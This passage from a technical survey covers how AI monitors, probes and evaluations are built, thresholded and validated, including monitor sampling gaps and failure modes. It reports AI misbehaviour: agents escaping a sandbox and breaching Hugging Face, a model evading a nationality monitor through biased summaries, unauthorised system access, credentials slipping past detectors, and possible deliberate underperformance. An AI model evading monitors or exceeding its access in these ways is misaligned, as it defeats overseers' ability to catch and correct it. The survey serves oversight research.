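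The probe may be responding to something simpler than a belief about being tested. MASK prompts differ from everyday conversations in topic and style, and a control with random directions can't rule out that the probe detects those differences. Steering experiments provide some causal evidence in the probe's favour. In three of the four models that Heidari and colleagues steered, pushing the activations towards the evaluation side made the model mention tests more often. This shows that the direction can affect what a model writes about tests, but not that it makes the model behave better.

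Anthropic suppressed representations of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and repeated some of its tests to measure the effect on behaviour. The model became modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic takes this as some evidence that the model isn't hiding worse behaviour, but acknowledges it hasn't shown that the method would reliably expose a model that was. It also didn't use the method in its most realistic tests.

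Models with a planted property could supply the missing positive control. The five misaligned models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* misbehave only when their instructions suggest that oversight is low. If suppressing evaluation awareness doesn't make models like these misbehave, a null result with the same method on a new model means very little. If it does, the method has passed a test, although an explicit instruction about oversight is a much plainer cue than the cues a model might notice on its own.

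Evaluators can also make tests harder to recognise. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a tool, built on Petri, that simulates realistic deployment. Anthropic's tests can now include copies of its real code and real user sessions. Anthropic relies most on its record of actual work inside the company, where there is no test to recognise. But ordinary work rarely includes the strange or extreme situations in which a dangerous tendency might appear, so evaluators still have to stage those.

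## How monitors are built, set and tested

A monitor has an advantage over a staged test because it checks what an AI system does in real use. But almost all of that use is harmless, so the people who build monitors have to keep false alarms very rare without missing too many of the cases they care about.

### Deciding what to flag and finding examples

People building a monitor need a rule that separates bad cases from harmless ones that look similar. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on a monitor for requests whose answers would help someone carry out a cyberattack. A request for help breaking into a database should trigger it, but a question about how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017 should not, although it uses much of the same vocabulary. The researchers call such harmless lookalikes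 "hard negatives", and cybersecurity experts collected and labelled them along with the attack requests.

The rule also has to specify how much of a record counts as one case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests hadn't covered. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* describes one incident in which a credential never appeared as a single string that a detector could recognise. A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss this, so OpenAI added one that examines the whole sequence of actions.

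Because bad cases are rare, builders usually have to make some themselves. Kramár and colleagues generated conversations that start innocently and turn malicious after several turns, and others that discuss security for just as long without turning malicious. They also placed attack requests before, after or among whole code repositories, creating inputs of up to about a million tokens.

Other methods find real cases. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using language models to find conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. These conversations are about twice as likely to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. Reviewers who read them can find more violations in the same time, but mostly the kind that upsets users. A monitor that catches 90% of those may catch far fewer of the violations that users don't notice.

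The builders then need separate examples for training the monitor, setting its threshold and measuring its error rates. Kramár and colleagues deliberately made these sets differ. Their harmless training examples included traffic from one Google product, while the traffic in the threshold and test sets came from another product. They set the threshold on harmless non-coding requests, then tested the monitor on harmless coding requests. This makes the test harder, but a monitor in use will also receive requests unlike its training examples.

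### Why deception is hard to label

To label a message as deceptive, someone has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve, whereas security experts can usually tell from a message whether it asks for help with an attack. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence. Their paper focuses on strategic deception, which means systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve some outcome.

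One difficulty is that some deceptive behaviour involves no strategy. An opossum plays dead by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Researchers can test whether a model's deception is strategic by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes sensibly. A poker player, for example, will stop bluffing if her opponent obviously isn't fooled.

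Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this or picked up a habit of writing that way, and the summaries alone are not enough to tell which.

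Role-play also makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. Researchers often put a model in a fictional scenario that encourages deception, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did in 2025 when they tested deception probes. The model may only be following the script, without intending to mislead anyone. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about prompts from MASK, the lying test. They also found that a prompt can sometimes change what a model appears to believe, so that an apparent lie is honest given its new beliefs.

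Such mistakes can make a worse detector score higher than a better one. Suppose a test has 100 cases labelled as deception, of which 60 are strategic and 40 are role-play. A detector that flags every strategic case and no role-play cases has a true positive rate of 60%. A detector that flags 30 strategic cases and 38 role-play cases has a rate of 68%, even though it misses half of the strategic cases, which are the ones the researchers want to find.

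Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers can label knowing falsehoods instead of intentions, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do, or take labels from a model's written reasoning. They can also train model organisms to deceive, or collect deception from real use. Smith and colleagues think each of these helps but none is enough alone. For instance, labels from written reasoning are sound for current models but may not be for later ones.

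Their argument matters less for many everyday monitors. If a programming agent claims that failed tests passed, its user wants an alert whatever the motive, and the test output is enough to label the case. But a true positive rate measured on such cases is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch a model that deceives on purpose and knows it is being watched.

### Choosing what the monitor reads

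A monitor can read a model's inputs, replies, actions, activations or chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. The Gemini monitor reads only inputs.

The easiest monitor to build is a language model with a prompt that describes what to flag. It can read any text and needs no training examples, though the builders still need some to test it. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking everything with a model as capable as the one it watches could double the cost of running the service. Such a monitor can also make silly mistakes. According to Business Standard, Anthropic has cautioned that a model acting as judge may rate a reply containing harmful information as safe because the reply also includes a warning.

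A probe needs far less computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models they compared them with.

Reading the chain of thought only helps if the reasoning reveals what the monitor is looking for. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this monitorability, and defines it as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published a set of tests for it in December 2025. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses six of them, in which a monitor reads the chain of thought and some background but never the final answer. They are of three types:

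- In intervention tests, researchers run questions with and without some outside influence, such as a hint, to find out how it changes the model's behaviour. The monitor then has to detect the influence from the reasoning.
- In process tests, the reasoning should reveal the steps needed to solve the task.
- In outcome tests, the monitor has to predict some property of the final reply.

For the outcome tests, the score is the geometric mean of the monitor's sensitivity (its true positive rate) and its specificity (one minus its false positive rate):

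$$g=\sqrt{\text{TPR}\times(1-\text{FPR})}$$

A monitor that catches 90% of cases and has a false positive rate of 20% has a specificity of 0.8, so it scores √(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.85. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because its specificity is zero.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores intervention tests differently. Suppose a hint raises a model's pass rate from 20% to 80%. At least 60 of every 80 passes with the hint must then be due to it, which is a share *R* of 75%. The score compares this share with how often the monitor attributes a pass to the hint:

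$$\text{score}=\min\left(\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{hint, pass})}{R},\,1\right)$$

If the monitor flags 60% of the passes, the score is 0.6/0.75, or 0.8. Dividing by *R* avoids lowering a monitor's score for passes that would have happened anyway. But a monitor that flags every pass gets a perfect 1, so this score needs to be reported with a false positive rate.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to grade the reasoning itself for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The researchers checked the grader on reasoning they had deliberately degraded, then found high monitorability in several leading models. However, a model that took its answer from a hint could still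 write a clear and complete argument for it, which would score well on both measures. An intervention test could catch the model's use of the hint. Emmons and colleagues say their method complements tests with deliberately evasive models and can't replace them.

None of these scores has a pass mark. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) says it is unclear how much monitorability would be enough for safety in a particular use.

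Developers can also ruin this source of evidence by penalising a model during training whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, because the model may learn to hide the misconduct instead of stopping it. According to Diario TI's article *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged when a training example sets off a monitor.

### What long inputs did to the Gemini probes

A probe scores each token, so its builders have to decide how to combine those scores into one score for the whole input. The simplest method is averaging, which works badly when an attack request is hidden in a lot of harmless code. Suppose the request has 100 tokens that score +5 each and the code has 900,000 tokens that score −1 each. The average is −0.999, compared with −1 for the code alone.

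Attention probes take a weighted average of token scores, giving larger weights to tokens that seem relevant, but a huge number of small weights can still outweigh a few large ones. Taking the highest score instead avoids this problem but makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold by chance, about 0.1% of inputs with 1,000 tokens and 59% of inputs with 900,000 tokens would cause a false alarm.

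Kramár and colleagues tried all of these methods, mostly with probes trained only on short inputs:

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, using highest scores | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention probe, using the highest ten-token average | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 1.34% | 1.17% |
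| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% |

The ten-token average is a compromise that reduces the influence of a single odd token but still lets a short request stand out. The researchers chose this probe for further experiments. Training on long inputs worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The chosen probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those that a language model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%. But Flash wrongly flagged about twice as many of the short hard negatives. Another probe had a weighted error of 2.50%, against 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Kramár and colleagues say at one point that it outperformed every language model. A fairer summary, and roughly the one they give elsewhere, is that it performed comparably at a tiny fraction of the cost. Google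 DeepMind has since used what it learned to put probes into public versions of Gemini.

### Setting the threshold

To choose a threshold, the builders have to decide how much missed cases and false alarms matter. Kramár and colleagues gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2. The examples they used for setting the threshold contained only ordinary traffic and short attacks, so they chose the threshold that minimised

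$$\frac{50\cdot\text{FPR}+5\cdot\text{FNR}}{55}$$

where FNR is the false negative rate, the share of attacks that the monitor misses. Suppose a lower threshold would reduce the FNR from 10% to 6% but raise the FPR from 0.3% to 0.8%. The weighted error would rise from 1.18% to 1.27%, so they would keep the higher threshold.

Weighting the false positive rate (FPR) ten times as heavily as the false negative rate (FNR) can still imply that a missed attack is much worse than a false alarm, because the weights apply to rates and harmless requests are far more common than attacks. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a one-point rise in the FPR would affect 9,999 times as many requests as a one-point rise in the FNR. A tenfold weight on the FPR would therefore imply that a missed attack is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If one request in a million were an attack, the same weight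 would imply that it is about 100,000 times as bad. Builders therefore need at least a rough idea of how common bad cases are to interpret their weights.

The researchers trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on the threshold-setting examples. This typically reduced test error by only about 0.3 points, whereas changing from the plain average to the best design reduced it from 6.4% to 2.5%.

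### Rare events and second stages

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 records, of which 100 are bad. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 0.1%, much lower than that of most of the Gemini probes on ordinary traffic. A second, more careful monitor then checks everything the first one flags. It keeps 95% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms:

| | Bad records | Harmless records | Share that are bad |
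|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the first monitor | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| Kept by the second monitor | about 86 | about 20 | 81% |

If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, checking takes about 182 hours with the first monitor alone and about 18 hours with the pair. The pair misses the ten cases that the first monitor missed, plus four or five more.

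If the builders measured the 95% and the 2% on ordinary records, this calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes, both among bad records and among harmless ones. That is probably false, because the harmless records that the first monitor wrongly flags are often confusing ones, such as a security lesson that reads like an attack, and the second monitor may well flag them too. If the second monitor kept 20% of the false alarms, about 200 would be left, and only 30% of the final alarms would be real. The builders can avoid the assumption by testing the second monitor on records that the first one has flagged.

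A second stage can also catch cases the first stage missed, if it sees more than the flagged cases. Kramár and colleagues let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, on both sides of the threshold, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A combination costing about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone also outperformed it, although the error bars are wide and most overlap.

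OpenAI monitors agents inside the company in up to four stages, which its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) calls layers. Diario TI describes how they work. Probes come first and are set to catch as much as possible, even if that causes false alarms. A language model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools. If that model finds something suspicious, an investigating agent can read the full history and run code in a sandbox. For sensitive work, a final stage compares the transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. The logs don't depend on what the agent wrote, so this stage is less likely to repeat the mistakes of the others.

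OpenAI also sends on a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag, because it is still finding out whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. In the example above, where the first monitor misses ten bad records, a 5% sample of unflagged records would have a 60% chance of containing none of them. If the monitor failed completely and missed all 100, the sample would contain five on average, and the chance of it containing none would be under 1%. The next stage would still have to recognise the bad records in the sample. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI's most advanced training runs and the internal traffic of its programming agent Codex skip the probes and go straight to the language model.

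Smaller samples offer much less protection. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic, and that this traffic included cybersecurity tests in which its models accessed real systems without permission. A 0.2% sample has only an 18% chance of including at least one of 100 bad records.

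### Getting an alert to someone who can act

Diario TI reports that OpenAI's most urgent alerts usually reach its security and training teams within 15 minutes. False alarms are too common for the company to page people around the clock for every alert, so only alerts from its most advanced training runs can page someone at night. Most others wait until office hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex traffic. It is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

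OpenAI relies more on automatic action when outside customers use its most capable cybersecurity models with tools. The monitor can pause a conversation and alert a business customer, but it doesn't routinely pass cases to OpenAI's own reviewers.

### How little a few incidents can prove

Suppose a monitor catches all 30 of the real incidents that its builders have on record. If its true positive rate were *p*, and the incidents were independent, the chance of catching all 30 would be *p*³⁰. The lowest rate that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

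$$p^{30}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=0.05^{1/30}\approx 0.905$$

Catching 30 out of 30 incidents supports only the claim that a monitor's true positive rate is above about 90%. To support a claim of 99%, it would have to catch 299 out of 299. If 100 records per million are bad, the builders would have to find every bad record in about three million to collect 299 of them.

False positive rates are easier to measure because harmless records are plentiful. If the monitor is tested on 3,000 of them and raises no alarms, its false positive rate is probably below 0.1%.

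The 90% figure also depends on the 30 incidents being a fair sample of what the monitor will encounter. Thirty transcripts from agents in the same attack are closer to one incident than to thirty. How the incidents were found also matters. AI News reports that an OpenAI monitor based on GPT-5.4 reviewed tens of millions of records from the company's programming agents and caught every incident that employees had reported, along with others that they hadn't. This is a good result, but employees report only the incidents they notice, which are probably easier for a monitor to catch.

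### Testing on recorded and simulated incidents

Builders can test monitors by replaying real incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from the sandbox of a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later ran its improved monitors on the recorded activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that they would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

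The replay is a useful positive control, and a monitor that failed it would be in serious trouble. But OpenAI had expanded its monitoring because of this incident, so it knew what the monitors had to catch. The replay also takes for granted that the monitors are running. In July they weren't, because OpenAI hadn't turned on its monitors for misbehaviour in those tests. (METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that tested an earlier version of the system, also found traffic that it never checked.)

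A case from September is better evidence that the whole system can work, because nobody had prepared it as a test. A model in training used a fault in the network settings to reach the internet. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. We can't use the case to estimate a true positive rate, though, because people might never have learned of an escape that the monitors missed.

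OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and artificial transcripts. It can produce many of these, but like planted behaviours, they may not resemble the real thing. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a related problem with its tests of models. Some models heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, apparently in part because of what they thought was being tested. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use. Simulated attacks may likewise show which of two monitors is better, even if the monitors' detection rates are different in real use.

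A comparison of monitors can be unfair if the builders have tuned one more than the others. In OpenAI's tests, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that it had optimised the prompt for Sol, which explains part of the difference. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's account gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how large the difference was or how many attacks the best monitor missed.

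## Adapting an instrument to a new model, language or use

OpenAI had tuned its monitor's prompt for one model, which made the comparison with two others unfair. Similar problems are common because building an instrument from scratch takes a lot of work, so people often adapt an existing one. They translate a test into Korean, run an old probe on a new model, or use a research benchmark to decide whether a product is safe to sell. The evidence that the instrument works comes from its original conditions, so they have to find out how much of it still applies.

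### When equal scores mean equal ability

Psychologists have a name for what an adapted test needs: measurement invariance. A test item has it if people of equal ability are equally likely to get the item right, whichever group they belong to. If *θ* is a person's ability, *g* is the group, and *X* = 1 means a correct answer, then

$$P(X=1\mid\theta,g)=P(X=1\mid\theta)$$

Suppose American and Norwegian children are equally good at arithmetic. One test item asks for 7 × 8, and 70% of each group get it right. Another asks how many outs a baseball team makes in nine full innings. The arithmetic is easy, but a child has to know that a team makes three outs per inning, so 70% of the Americans and 40% of the Norwegians get it right. If a test has 15 items like the first and five like the second, the Americans will average 14 and the Norwegians 12.5, although their ability is the same.

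One group may score lower on an item because it is weaker at the subject, not because the item is unfair, so psychologists compare people who did equally well on the rest of the test. This method finds a few bad items among many good ones, but it can't find a fault that makes every item harder for one group by the same amount, because that group will then look weaker at the subject.

Translating a test can introduce faults that change a model's score. If a model scores 70% in English and 60% in Malay, it may be worse at Malay, or the Malay version may be a worse test. Someone has to read the items and the answers to find out which.

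### A new language

Members of the International Network used over 6,000 newly translated prompts to test the safety of two open models in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Some prompts were requests for help with crimes or for private information, and others were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and human annotators then judged the responses too.

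Some prompts changed their meaning in translation. One asked a model to forge handwriting, but the Malay version used "menyalin", which means "copy" and sounds much more innocent. A better translation would fix that prompt, but not one about misusing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The annotator for Cantonese applied Canadian law, under which the poem's copyright had expired, so the prompt no longer tested anything.

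A model can also look safe because it misunderstood the prompt. One French prompt told the model never to discuss space travel, then asked it to decode a message about the first crewed moon landing. The model passed because it wrongly decoded the message as a question about the largest country in the world. Errors like this raise the safety score in languages that a model handles badly, while other translation faults may lower it. Vij and colleagues found that safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker than in English, generally by no more than 10 to 15%. This is plausible, but such faults make the size of the gap uncertain.

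The judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese responses, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. In Farsi, it recognised a refusal only if the refusal came at the start. English refusals usually start with "I cannot", but the Farsi ones often gave the explanation first, perhaps because a blunt refusal would be impolite. Two equally firm refusals could therefore get different labels, which is the same problem as in the baseball example.

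Results from one of the Japanese tests show what such errors do to a score:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 400 | 400 |
| Unacceptable according to people | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable responses the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable responses the judge flagged | 0 | 0 |

The judge agreed with people about acceptability on 90% of the first model's responses and 95% of the second's, but it missed half of the first model's unacceptable responses and nearly two thirds of the second's. It rated about 90% and 97% of the responses acceptable, while people rated 80% and 92.5% acceptable. Across all the languages, the most common reason for disagreement was that a response opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge often accepted such responses.

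The human labels are not perfect either. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdicts while they worked. They found no false alarms, perhaps partly because they deferred to the judge whenever it flagged something.

The network kept the verdicts separate from the annotation sheets in its next exercise, which tested agents in nine languages. For *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had to translate the agents' tools as well as their tasks. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool's code, the tool would fail. On some harmless tasks, an agent that couldn't get its tools to work failed the safety test, so a translation error could make the model look unsafe.

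Two models judged the agents. One disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. Those rates are higher than in the earlier exercise, and Seah and colleagues think agents are probably harder to judge than conversations. They acknowledge that the comparison is weak evidence for this, because the models, risks, tasks and some of the languages also changed.

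### How much of a language gap is real

In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) at Meta tried to measure how much of the gap in scores between languages comes from the test itself. They translated an English test in which agents handle emails, calendars and similar things on a simulated phone. To keep names consistent, their software built a table of recurring people, places and other terms, and translated each one the same way throughout. They ran seven agents in English and ten other languages, and counted a task as solved if an agent completed it in any of three attempts.

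Every agent did 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points worse outside English. Caciolai and colleagues sorted the failures behind this gap by cause and attribute 55% of the gap to the agents, 35% to translation defects and 10% to grading faults.

They conclude that the gap is mostly real, and stress that translation defects affected only 6.4% of task-language combinations. Both figures can be right, because a gap of 9 to 18 points itself comes from a fairly small share of the tasks. But treating the gap as a measure of the agents' language skills considerably overstates the problem. If the shares were the same for every agent, about 4 of the 8.8 points that Gemini 3.1 Pro lost would come from the test.

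### A new model

Testers have to decide what to keep the same when they evaluate a new model. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that every model should be graded the same way. Prompts and settings may have to differ if the aim is to find what each model can do, because a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about its abilities.

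Kimi 2.6 scored almost zero with the scaffold that the other six agents used, so Caciolai and colleagues gave it a different one. This was sensible, because a score near zero would have mostly reflected the scaffold. Kimi's scores in English can still be compared with its scores in other languages, but the change weakens any comparison between Kimi and the other agents.

Ordinary settings can cause the same difficulty. In the cybersecurity part of the agent exercise, Seah and colleagues found that one model did worse at temperatures above 0.85 while another was hardly affected, probably because its other sampling settings already limited the randomness. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million barely helped the first model, even though it had run out of tokens on about 81% of its failed attempts at the harder set of tasks. The UK AI Security Institute found that raising the limit did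 help newer models, so testers need to repeat this check for each model.

A grader's error rates may also change with the model it grades. In the Japanese results, the judge caught 51% of the first model's unacceptable responses and 37% of the second's. If someone corrected the second model's count with the first model's rate, they would estimate that 5.4% of its responses were unacceptable, when people found 7.5%. (With only 30 unacceptable responses from the second model, the difference between the two rates could be chance. That is a reason to collect more labels, since the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 55%.)

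### Probes and dictionaries on a model they weren't built for

Interpretability tools are easier to misuse in this way because they still run without visible errors. Developers make a chat model by further training a base model, which has only learned to predict text. The two usually have activations of the same size, so a probe or sparse autoencoder built for the base model will run on the chat model and return numbers that look normal.

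The earlier probe with two-number activations shows what might go wrong. Examples with the property averaged (2, 1), the rest averaged (0, 1), and the probe flagged any score above 2. If both groups are normally distributed with a variance of 1 in each direction, the probe catches 84% of the real cases and wrongly flags 16% of the others. If the further training then adds 1 to the first number of every activation, the same probe will catch 98% of the real cases but also flag half of the others.

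The probe still separates the two groups as well as before, so its AUC hasn't changed. Only the threshold is wrong, and a modest set of labelled examples from the chat model is enough to reset it. If further training had moved the property to the second number, no threshold would help and the probe would need retraining. It makes sense to measure the AUC on the new model before adjusting anything, because it distinguishes these two cases.

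The obvious check for a sparse autoencoder trained on a base model is whether it reconstructs the chat model's activations about as well as the base model's. Poor reconstruction is a clear warning, but good reconstruction is weaker evidence than it seems, because Korznikov and colleagues found that a dictionary can explain most of the variance and still miss most of the directions. Behaviour added by chat training, such as refusing certain requests, might account for only a small part of the activations and be missing from the dictionary. A better test would use a chat model with a planted behaviour that the base model lacks. If no dictionary entry responds to that behaviour, the dictionary is unlikely to help find other new behaviours.

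A new release may have activations of a different size, in which case the old probe won't run. Developers can still reuse their labelled examples if the labels describe only the text, such as whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack. Labels for lies also depend on what the model believes. A false statement that was a lie for the old model may be an honest mistake for the new one, so developers have to check the new model's beliefs before reusing those labels.

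The method itself may not transfer to a new model. Reblitz-Richardson found that an attribution method suited to models built like Llama gave the wrong total for OLMo-3.

### From comparing models to certifying them

Sometimes the model and the test stay the same, and only the decision based on the scores changes. Researchers build most benchmarks to find out which model or method is better. Companies and governments then use the scores to decide whether a system is good or safe enough to use.

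In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo, who works on AI measurement at Stanford, blames this shift for a seemingly endless argument. Critics in policy say that benchmark scores are almost no evidence of whether a system is fit for a real setting. Machine-learning researchers reply that benchmarks have guided a decade of progress. Koyejo thinks both sides are right, because the researchers use a benchmark as a compass, to find which direction is better, while the critics object to its use as a certificate that a system is fit for a real setting.

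His best evidence is a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, who built a new test set for the image benchmark ImageNet. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it than on the original, but their order hardly changed. Two models that scored 85% and 80% on the old images would both meet a 75% requirement. If each lost 12 points on the new images, they would keep their order but both would fail. The Japanese safety test shows the same pattern on a small scale. The judge ranked the two models in the same order as people did, but made both look safer than they were.

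The ranking isn't always reliable either. As Koyejo points out, the ImageNet result covers one kind of change, a harder set of examples of the same task. If one developer trains its models heavily on the kind of task in a benchmark and another doesn't, the ranking will be distorted. So using a benchmark to rank models also requires evidence, though of a different sort.

Mistakes also do more harm when a score serves as a certificate. A research team that misreads a benchmark wastes a training run, but if a system passes a certification test when it shouldn't, the harm may fall on people who had no say in the matter. Regulators often can't try a system on a small scale first, as a company can, so they need public, standardised and comparable evidence before it is in use. Benchmarks appeal to them for this reason, but developers have every reason to aim at whatever number the rule contains.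 Certificates exist in narrower fields such as aviation and medical devices, but Koyejo says nobody has a general one for open-ended AI systems.

Salaudeen and colleagues note that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and that developers of models in the high-risk class have many more obligations. They warn that the classification may mean little if the benchmarks don't capture the risk.

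Using a score to decide which models need closer examination is easier to defend than using it to declare a model safe, because the examination can correct a mistaken high score but nothing corrects a mistaken low one. Attaching extra duties to high scores may also reverse the usual incentive. Developers normally want high scores, so people who check benchmarks look for memorised answers and other things that inflate them. A developer who wants to avoid the duties might prefer a low score, and those checks wouldn't detect a model that was deliberately underperforming.

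### How to re-validate an adapted instrument

The first step is to run the adapted version on reference cases with known answers, including some designed to catch a grader that ignores the content. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) tested three models as judges of translated conversations, using checklists. In one test, the researchers reversed the expected answers while keeping the content the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy fell from 96.6% on the original questions to 38.6% on the reversed ones, which suggests that it had been favouring one answer regardless of the content. The researchers ruled it out as their main judge.

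Next, the old and new versions should run side by side on the same material, with one change at a time. Caciolai and colleagues wanted to replace both the model that graded their test and its instructions, whose examples were all in English. They tried all four combinations of old and new model and instructions on records of agents' work that people had labelled. On the English records, all four matched the human labels about equally well, and the new grader agreed with the old one almost perfectly (kappa 0.98).

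They then repeated the check in the other languages. On the records where the judge's opinion mattered, kappa ranged from 0.89 in Turkish to 0.97 in Mandarin. These results are reassuring, but the test was slightly too easy because the records were machine translations of the English ones. An agent working in Turkish may write things that don't appear in translated English records.

The error rates therefore also need measuring on the new population. The safest way is to have people label a random sample without seeing the grader's verdicts. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) did this with 1,080 responses in six languages, and fixed the sample before the grader had finished. The grader agreed with people on 80.3% of the responses overall, but on 89.8% for one set of questions and 69.3% for another, so a single average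 can hide the cases where a grader is least reliable. Agreement was also lower when a response mixed languages, which matters for tests like the Japanese one, where certain models answered in English 62% of the time.

If the old and new error rates differ, the testers can correct the scores, repair the instrument or claim less. Often they only have the resources to claim less. The Farsi prompts in the joint exercise, for example, were in formal Farsi, while people who chat with a model may write differently, so the results support a claim about formal, translated requests. Testers could reasonably use the Japanese judge to pick out responses for people to read, since everything it flagged was unacceptable. But they shouldn't include its count of acceptable responses in a safety report without a correction.

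## Keeping harnesses and test environments in working order

A harness can start giving wrong scores even if nobody adapts it to anything new, because it relies on data files, software libraries and models that other people maintain and that can change between runs. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) present what they believe is the first study of harnesses as software products, including what goes wrong with them.

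### What users of 57 harnesses report

The researchers took 45 harnesses from a public list of machine-learning tools and found 12 more by searching GitHub. All 57 are open source, fairly popular and still active. By January 2026, people had posted 19,638 issues about them, including bug reports, feature requests and questions.

Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 377 issues by hand, recording each one's cause and the stage of evaluation it concerned. They adjusted their instructions to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, until its labels agreed well with theirs, then had it label the rest. This left 16,560 issues that affect the running of evaluations. Causes were hard to judge, and the two researchers' labels for them had a kappa of only 0.76. After discussion, they settled on a final set of labels, which the model's labels matched with a kappa of 0.87. That figure may be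 too high, because they had tuned the model's instructions against those same labels.

The stage where the harness loads models, datasets and graders accounts for 41.4% of the issues, such as failed logins, changed addresses and files that no longer load. The most common causes are missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs and outputs (17.2%). Only 8.3% of the issues, or about 1,370, concern code that runs normally but calculates the wrong result.

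Zhao and colleagues also found that 13 of the 57 harnesses (22.8%) can report the uncertainty of a score, and five (8.8%) can warn users when a score is worse than in an earlier run.

### Why a wrong score can do more harm than a crash

A crash stops the run, so somebody notices and no false result gets out. Suppose a laboratory runs 200 evaluations a month. A bug that crashes one in ten of them causes 20 reruns a month. A scoring bug that affects one in fifty and goes unnoticed for a year produces 48 wrong scores, which people may already have used to choose a model or write a paper.

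One such bug was in a Hugging Face library that scores how well a model outlines objects in images. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU). If *TP* is the number of pixels the model correctly marks as part of the object, *FP* the number it wrongly marks and *FN* the number it misses, then

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN},\qquad \text{the library's version}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

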